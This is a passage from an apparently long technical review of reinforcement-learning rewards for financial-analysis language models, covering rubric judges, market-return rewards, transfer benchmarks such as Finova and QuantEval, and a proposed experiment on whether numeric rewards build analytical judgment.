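The solver also handles missing figures. It reports that a borrower complies if the formula holds for every possible value of those figures, is in breach if it holds for none, and is "undetermined" otherwise. Suppose Harwell's lease liabilities were unknown, and the agreement counted leases but not the warehouse gain. With other debt of 145 and EBITDA of 50, Harwell would comply only if the leases were at most 5, so the result would be undetermined. If the other debt were 160, Harwell would be in breach whatever the leases came to. An analyst makes the same distinction when deciding which questions to ask a borrower.

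However, *FormaFin*'s tests give each defined term as a single amount. Someone else has already decided whether the warehouse gain belongs in EBITDA, and that decision requires most of the judgment in Harwell's case. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the formula is right. Across three training runs, 397 formulas gave the correct answers for every set of borrower figures, but 50 of them differed from the reference formula, mostly because they applied a condition before its start date. A borrower can also comply with every condition in its existing loan and still be a bad candidate for a new one.

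### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a point value, that a person or a model judge applies to a response. It is the broadest of these four approaches because it can cover conflicting evidence, uncertainty and the client's circumstances. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 finance tasks with 10,264 criteria written by people with a relevant master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years of experience. Some criteria assess how a response handles uncertainty or discloses risks, and some deduct points for faults such as discussing an irrelevant rule.

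Experts don't always agree on whether a response meets a criterion, even though the criteria are supposed to be objective. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.589 between two experts and 0.605 between the best model judge and the experts. The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but a reward based on such verdicts is much noisier than one based on comparing two numbers.

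Deng and colleagues report much closer agreement, with their judge's scores differing from a financial expert's by an average of 1.6 points out of 100. But both followed the same detailed rubric, so the agreement shows that the judge applied the rubric as the expert did and is little evidence that the rubric rewards good judgment. For cases like Ruiheng's, the rubric gives 3 points each to the overall rating and the recommendation and the other 94 to the analysis and the report, although it counts a favourable rating despite clear signs of high risk as a critical failure. A model could therefore raise its score considerably by being thorough without getting better at the final decision.

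Deng and colleagues gave AI agents feedback from the rubrics. The agents stored lessons from earlier cases, and their scores rose by 9 to 19 points without any change to the underlying model. Report quality improved the most. Structure and coverage evidently carried over from one case to the next more easily than conclusions and the handling of evidence did.

Little evidence exists so far on using rubrics as rewards for financial analysis. *FinanceHarness* (2026) used GRPO to train a research system on 172 tasks, with a reward that combined model-written criteria with a judge's overall assessment. Training raised the system's score by only 0.4 points. Better criteria or more tasks might have helped, so the result doesn't show that rubrics written by experts would fail.

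Expert time is the obvious constraint, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use less of it. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria for a model judge. Combined with a measure of search success, these criteria gave different rewards within 44% of the groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward. But the trained model only rewrote search queries for general questions, and it is surely easier to agree on what makes a good query than on whether to lend to Harwell.

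### Rewards from the market

A developer can also base the reward on market returns instead of expert judgment. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick Chinese stocks from daily news. The basic reward was the chosen stocks' return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and trading costs. A judge also scored from 0 to 1 how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together. One version of the reward added this score as a bonus, and another used it to scale the return. The table shows results for July to October 2025, averaged over five training runs.

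| Reward | Return in China | Judge's score in China | Return in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% |
| market return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% |
| return plus a bonus for the score | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% |
| return scaled by the score | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% |

When the market return was the only reward, the model made more money in China, but its reasoning got much worse and its hallucination rate rose from 2% to 23%. Adding the judge's score to the reward fixed this without reducing returns, although the same judge also measured the improvement.

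On US stocks, which were not part of the training, every trained version earned less than the untrained model. The shortfall for the scaled reward is small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that the model had learned to pick stocks in general. All five runs also covered the same four months, when the Chinese index rose 18%, so repeating the training doesn't show how the models would do in a falling market.

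The scaled reward multiplies a positive return by 0.5 + s and a negative one by 2 − s, where s is the judge's score for the reasoning. A well-reasoned pick with a score of 0.9 that loses 4% gets −4.4, while a badly reasoned one with a score of 0.1 that gains 4% gets +2.4. The score changes the size of the reward but not its sign, which still depends on luck. For a loan to Harwell, this kind of reward would also arrive slowly, because the bank wouldn't know whether its analyst had been right until the loan fell due.

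## Testing whether the training carries over to financial analysis

Sun and colleagues had to test their stock-picking model on American shares to learn that it had gained nothing there. Models trained on numeric answers or multiple-choice exams also need testing on tasks that differ from the ones they were rewarded for. Researchers have run some of these tests on longer filings, equations, customer requests, compliance and trading code. The gains mostly shrink as the tasks get further from the training questions, but many of the tests are too small or too poorly controlled to show why. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether numeric rewards improve a written analysis like the one the bank needs for Harwell.

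### Longer filings and equations

Qian and colleagues tested Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model both started from. The first test set has 100 questions that each depend on a single table, in filings that average about 4,300 tokens. The second has 300 questions that each need several tables, in filings that average about 40,000 tokens. The third has 90 short questions about financial equations, with figures from XBRL, the format companies use to label numbers in electronic filings.

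| Model | Filings, one table | Filings, several tables | XBRL equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.0% | 17.7% | 42.2% |
| Fin-R1 | 37.0% | 13.7% | 30.0% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 35.0% | 14.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 17.7% | 83.3% |
| Fin-o1-8B, fine-tuning only | 57.0% | 23.3% | 82.2% |
| Fin-o1-8B, with GRPO | 56.0% | 26.3% | 84.4% |

Both older financial models did worse than their starting model on long filings, although both beat it on FinQA in the same paper. Qian and colleagues blame the training data, which was mostly short texts and knowledge questions.

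The drops are too small to support much of an explanation. Of the 400 filing questions, the starting model got 94 right, Fin-R1 got 78 and DianJin-R1-7B got 79. Each drop is about 1.3 or 1.4 standard errors. Oddly, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 14.7% on the longest filings, less than the version with a tenth of the parameters, so the test settings probably affected the results.

General reasoning models with no financial training show the same pattern as DianJin-R1-7B. QwQ-32B scored 10 points lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on both sets of filings and 19 points higher on the equations. Two other reasoning models of that size also lost points on filings and gained them on equations. Training models to reason at length seems to cause this. One possible reason is again the paper's limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which is enough for reasoning about a short equation but perhaps not about a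 long filing.

The equation scores are also weak evidence about the effect of rewards. DianJin-R1-7B got 75 of the 90 questions right (83%) and its starting model got 38, a difference far too large to be chance. But its rewards came only from exam questions answered with a letter, and most reasoning models in the test scored between 81% and 89%. It probably gained the skill by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Fin-R1 also imitated DeepSeek-R1, but it fell to 27 right answers, and nobody has explained why.

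Fin-o1-8B did much better than its starting model, Qwen3-8B, on both sets of filing questions. However, its training data included DocFinQA and DocMath-Eval, and both sets of questions come from DocMath-Eval. The improvement therefore reflects practice on the same type of task more than transfer. Most of it came from fine-tuning, and GRPO then added nine correct answers on the longer filings and lost one on the shorter ones.

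### Customer requests, compliance and trading code

Zheng and colleagues built Finova, a Chinese test, to assess whether a financial model is ready for deployment. Its questions are less like the rewarded ones. It has 1,350 items in six parts, and the overall score is the plain average of the six part scores. The table gives the team's results.

| Part of Finova | Items | Fin-R1 | DianJin-R1-7B | Qwen3-8B | Agentar-Fin-R1-8B |
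|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognising what a customer wants | 150 | 28.1% | 25.3% | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| picking out financial terms | 360 | 49.9% | 55.7% | 70.8% | 74.2% |
| choosing software tools | 258 | 20.9% | 22.5% | 40.3% | 48.1% |
| answering only from supplied data | 100 | 27.0% | 28.0% | 32.0% | 63.0% |
| mathematics, code and reasoning | 282 | 28.2% | 39.3% | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| safety and compliance | 200 | 76.0% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
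| average | 1,350 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 54.5% | 63.6% |

Four of the six parts test the components of a customer-service agent. In one kind of item, for example, a customer asks whether a set of funds is too concentrated, and the model has to name the software tools that would help answer the question. This work is useful but requires little of the judgment a credit analyst needs. Only the fifth part has questions like those in FinQA, and it counts for a sixth of the score.

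Agentar-Fin-R1-8B scored much higher than Qwen3-8B, its starting model, mostly because it was fine-tuned on generated examples that included the same types of task as the test, such as recognising intent and picking out terms. The first round of fine-tuning raised its score to 62.9%, and a later stage of GRPO and more fine-tuning added 0.7 points.

Two papers report very different gains on Finova from DianJin-R1-7B's training. Cao and colleagues report 42.7% for the trained model and 42.0% for its starting model. *QuantEval* reports 41.9% for the trained model and 30.6% for the same starting model. The difference in gains comes almost entirely from the starting model's scores, since the trained model's scores are about the same in both papers.

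#### A collapse on Finova

The most dramatic result on Finova comes from Cao and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a rule-based checker, without any fine-tuning first. The model's score fell from 44.9% to 20.5%. Despite this drop, their other runs make it doubtful that rule-based rewards damage a model's wider abilities.

| Starting point | Checker | Longest answer in the key | Questions | Finova before | Finova after |
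|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | rules | 1 token | 6,000 | 44.9% | 20.5% |
| fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | rules | 1 token | 6,000 | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | model judge | 1 token | 6,000 | 47.8% | 56.5% |
| fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | model judge | 16 tokens | 12,000 | 47.8% | 54.6% |
| fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | model judge | 128 tokens | 25,000 | 47.8% | 45.9% |

The second run used the same checker and answer length as the first but started from the fine-tuned model, and lost only about a point. The first run's collapse therefore depended on skipping fine-tuning, not only on the checker's rules. No run combined a model judge with the original Qwen3-8B, so it is unknown whether a judge would have prevented the collapse.

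The model from the first run kept its financial knowledge. Its score on FinEval, a test of Chinese financial knowledge, rose from 77.8% to 81.5%, and its average over the eight tests other than Finova fell by only 0.4 points. Part of the 24-point drop on Finova must have come from the customer-service parts. Reasoning and compliance together contribute about 21 points to the average in Zheng and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, so even scores of zero on both would not explain the whole drop. A likely cause is that the model had been rewarded for one-token answers and no longer wrote the lists and labelled terms that the customer-service parts require. The scores for each part would show whether this is right, but Cao and colleagues report only the average.

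The second and third runs give the cleanest comparison of checkers because they differ in nothing else. The run with the judge scored 9.8 points higher on Finova, nearly five standard errors if we count only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. This is surprising, since a rule and a judge should rarely disagree about a one-token answer. The judge may have accepted harmless variations that the rule rejected, such as a sentiment label with extra words around it. The run with the judge also scored 7.5 points higher on a test of sentiment in financial news.

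Each setting had only one training run, though, and the judged run with the longest answers ended below where it started. The final model, ODA-Fin-RL-8B, scored 54.6%, but much of its gain over the original Qwen3-8B could come from reasoning that the original could already do. Cao and colleagues list 44.9% for the original model as a result without reasoning, while Zheng and colleagues measured 54.5% when it reasoned before answering.

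#### From exams to trading strategies

*QuantEval* shows most clearly how gains change as tests move further from the training data, because it measures one model at the same training stages on several tests. It trains DianJin-R1-7B further on about 57,000 examples from public financial datasets, plus 7,000 built to match the format of its own test. The model is first fine-tuned, then trained using GRPO with rewards for format and accuracy.

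| Test | DianJin-R1-7B | GRPO only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Added by GRPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceIQ, Chinese exams | 62.3% | 69.2% | 72.2% | 77.9% | +5.7 |
| FinEval, Chinese financial knowledge | 58.7% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 72.7% | +2.2 |
| Finova | 41.9% | 43.7% | 44.8% | 45.5% | +0.7 |
| new test, quantitative reasoning | 42.8% | 44.1% | 47.8% | 48.4% | +0.6 |
| new test, financial knowledge | 50.3% | 51.8% | 53.2% | 52.2% | −1.0 |

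GRPO helped most on exams, which resemble the multiple-choice questions in the DianJin data, and hardly at all elsewhere. The 0.6-point gain on quantitative reasoning amounts to five of 855 questions, and the loss on knowledge to about seven of 660, so both could easily be chance. Human experts averaged 89% on the reasoning questions, so the model had plenty of room to improve.

Each of the 60 tasks in the last part of the test describes a trading strategy in words, and the model writes a program that trades 15 American shares and funds on historical data. The program fails if it crashes, calls the trading software incorrectly, uses future prices or breaks a risk limit, for example by holding more than 20% in one asset. If it runs, an evaluator compares its results with those of an expert's program. One comparison uses the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns vary.

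DianJin-R1-7B wrote no working strategy before the extra training. Its average error in the Sharpe ratio was 0.85 after fine-tuning and 0.72 after GRPO. The paper presents this as progress, but the average covers only strategies that ran, and the paper doesn't report how many did. If few did, one or two strategies could account for the change. Experts who wrote programs from the same descriptions had an average error of 0.07. Because the description specifies the strategy, even a perfect score would show only that the model can program it, and would be little evidence that the model could choose a good one.

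Even fewer tests cover whole assignments, in which a model searches for documents and writes up its findings. In *FinanceHarness*, a judge assigned the reward for such tasks. No published test seems to compare how well a model does this kind of work before and after training on numeric answers.

### Reports, advice and the evidence from other fields

Studies outside finance can partly fill this gap. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewards for checkable answers also make a model better at open-ended conversation, and the reverse. It varied the prompts and the type of reward separately, whereas earlier comparisons had changed both at once. Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same training method. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from an answer key or from a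 reward model trained on human preferences.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The last two columns show how often a model judge preferred the Qwen model's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model on two tests of open-ended requests. The first test corrects for response length.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Open requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Open requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
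| before training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| web questions, answer key | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training transferred better from chat to mathematics than in the other direction. Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts involved mathematics or statistics. Training with answer keys also improved open-ended responses, but much less than training on chat did. A second judge gave lower scores throughout but the same ranking.

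Even the improvement from answer keys may be misleading for finance. Qwen3-4B-Base had never learned to follow instructions, so almost any training could make its responses more usable. Financial developers usually start from models that already follow instructions. Yin and colleagues tested one such model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on mathematics with an answer key raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1%.

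If these results hold for finance, FinQA rewards would do little for the quality of a credit report. Combining the two kinds of training also lowered the AlpacaEval score, from 61.2% with chat training alone to 48.8% when mathematics with an answer key came first and 52.2% when it came second. The Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80% in both orders. But the study has no financial test, and a preference for one response over another is a poor measure of financial judgment. A judge might well prefer a fluent recommendation to lend Harwell the full $60 million even if the analysis didn't support it.

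In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on one kind of checkable question carries over to others. Their GURU collection has about 92,000 questions in six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) and tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from one area at a time, then tested them on all six.

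The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training questions came from another area, but they improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on the same kind of question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reward could bring those skills out, whereas tables required learning something new. The result is relevant to financial analysis because one of their two table datasets, MultiHierTT, uses tables from financial reports.

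For finance, this result implies that a developer can't expect rewards for mathematics alone to teach a model to read accounts. Rewards on FinQA or TAT-QA are useful here because they train the model on tables directly. The study did not test whether skill with tables carries over to deciding what a table means, but its result gives less reason to expect that it will.

Cheng and colleagues also found that selecting questions by difficulty improved results within an area but hurt transfer to other areas. Several financial developers select hard questions for their reward stage. If the same holds in finance, this practice could raise FinQA scores while making the model less useful for other work.

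### Why the gains fade

Short training texts, worse performance in other answer formats, forgetting and narrow rewards could each explain why the gains fade. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

The evidence that short training texts caused the decline comes mainly from the results on filings, which the limit on response length may also explain. A developer could easily check this by rerunning the same models with a response limit of 8,000 tokens. If Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B still scored below their starting model, the short training texts would become the more likely cause.

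The evidence better supports answer format as the explanation. In the Finova collapse, scores for financial knowledge held up, while the average on a test with many lists and labels fell by more than half. Fine-tuning beforehand almost entirely prevented the drop.

Fine-tuning seems to cause more forgetting than training with rewards does. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 697,000 raw examples, mostly without reasoning, and its average across nine tests fell from 71.5% to 66.1%. Fine-tuning on their filtered set, which included checked reasoning, avoided this loss. *QuantEval* reports a drop in knowledge of only one point, which it attributes partly to GRPO.

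For reports and advice, a narrow reward is the hardest explanation to rule out. A checker that scores only the final number gives the same reward with or without a careful caveat, so the model has no incentive to improve its caveats. Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. When they trained on web questions, replacing the answer key with a reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval and changed no mathematics score by more than 1.5 points. When they trained on competition mathematics, the same change added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, presumably because those questions leave little to say beyond the answer. FinQA's questions are similar in this respect, so a better reward might not help much there either.

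Training did carry over in some cases. The chat training in Yin and colleagues' study reduced reasoning errors on MATH-500 from 26.6% to 20.0% of questions, and badly formatted answers can't explain the drop. The best example in finance is the judged run, where rewards for one-token answers raised the Finova score by 8.7 points. If that result held up over several training runs, it would show that training with very simple answer keys can improve performance on very different tasks. So far, it comes from a single run, and another run with the same questions but a different checker showed no gain.

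### A test that could decide the question

A developer could test the two views by training four versions of one instruction-tuned model. All four would start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and use equal numbers of questions, sampled tokens and updates.

| Version | What the training questions specify | Training |
|---|---|---|
| A | the measure to calculate | fine-tuning on the model's own right answers |
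| B | the measure to calculate | reward for matching a numeric key |
| C | only the purpose of the calculation | reward for matching a numeric key |
| D | only the purpose of the calculation | reward from a judge that applies an expert rubric |

Comparing B with A shows the effect of the usual numeric reward. C differs from B only in leaving the choice of measure open, and D differs from C only in the reward. Each of the four gets three training runs, for 12 in total. Yin and colleagues' runs on a 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours each on eight GPUs. Financial prompts are longer, but training would probably still cost less than paying the experts.

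The first test would have two questions about each company's accounts. For Harwell, they would be "What was net profit without the gain from the warehouse?" and "How much of this year's profit can the bank expect again next year?" The correct answer to both is $18 million, but only the second question requires the model to decide that the gain should be excluded. The test should also include companies with no unusual gain and companies whose gains recur, such as a property company that sells buildings every year, because otherwise a model could learn to subtract every gain.

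The developer would calculate the share of companies where a model answers the second question correctly, counting only those where it answered the first correctly. This share reflects how well the model chooses a measure, separately from how well it calculates. The figures below are invented and assume, for simplicity, that a model never gets the second question right after missing the first.

| | Measure named | Purpose only | Right choice, when the calculation is right |
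|---|---|---|---|
| version A | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| version B, if it only calculates better | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| version B, if it also chooses better | 80% | 56% | 70% |

In the second row, the score on purpose-only questions rises by 10 points, and a developer who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that the model had gained judgment. About 1,000 companies should be enough to detect a 5-point change in the last column if the two versions agree on most questions.

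The second test would compare written credit recommendations from two versions of the model for the same company. A financial analyst would judge each pair without knowing which version wrote which, and a second analyst would repeat the comparison. They would separately score the choice of measures, the handling of conflicting evidence and the conclusion, while a program checked the arithmetic. All responses should have the same length limit, because in Yin and colleagues' study the model trained on chat wrote much longer answers than those trained with answer keys. With about 200 companies, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference if analysts preferred one version 60% of the time.

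The developer should publish the deciding results before training starts:

- **Numeric rewards build judgment** if B chooses the right measure at least 5 points more often than A in all three runs, and analysts prefer B's recommendations at least 60% of the time.
- **They build only skill at finding figures and calculating** if B calculates better than A, but the 90% interval for the difference in choosing stays within 5 points of zero and the 95% interval for the analysts' preference lies wholly below 60%.
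- **The questions are at fault, and not the numeric key,** if C passes the first test and B doesn't.
- **Written analysis needs expert criteria** if analysts prefer D's recommendations to A's at least 60% of the time, but not B's or C's.
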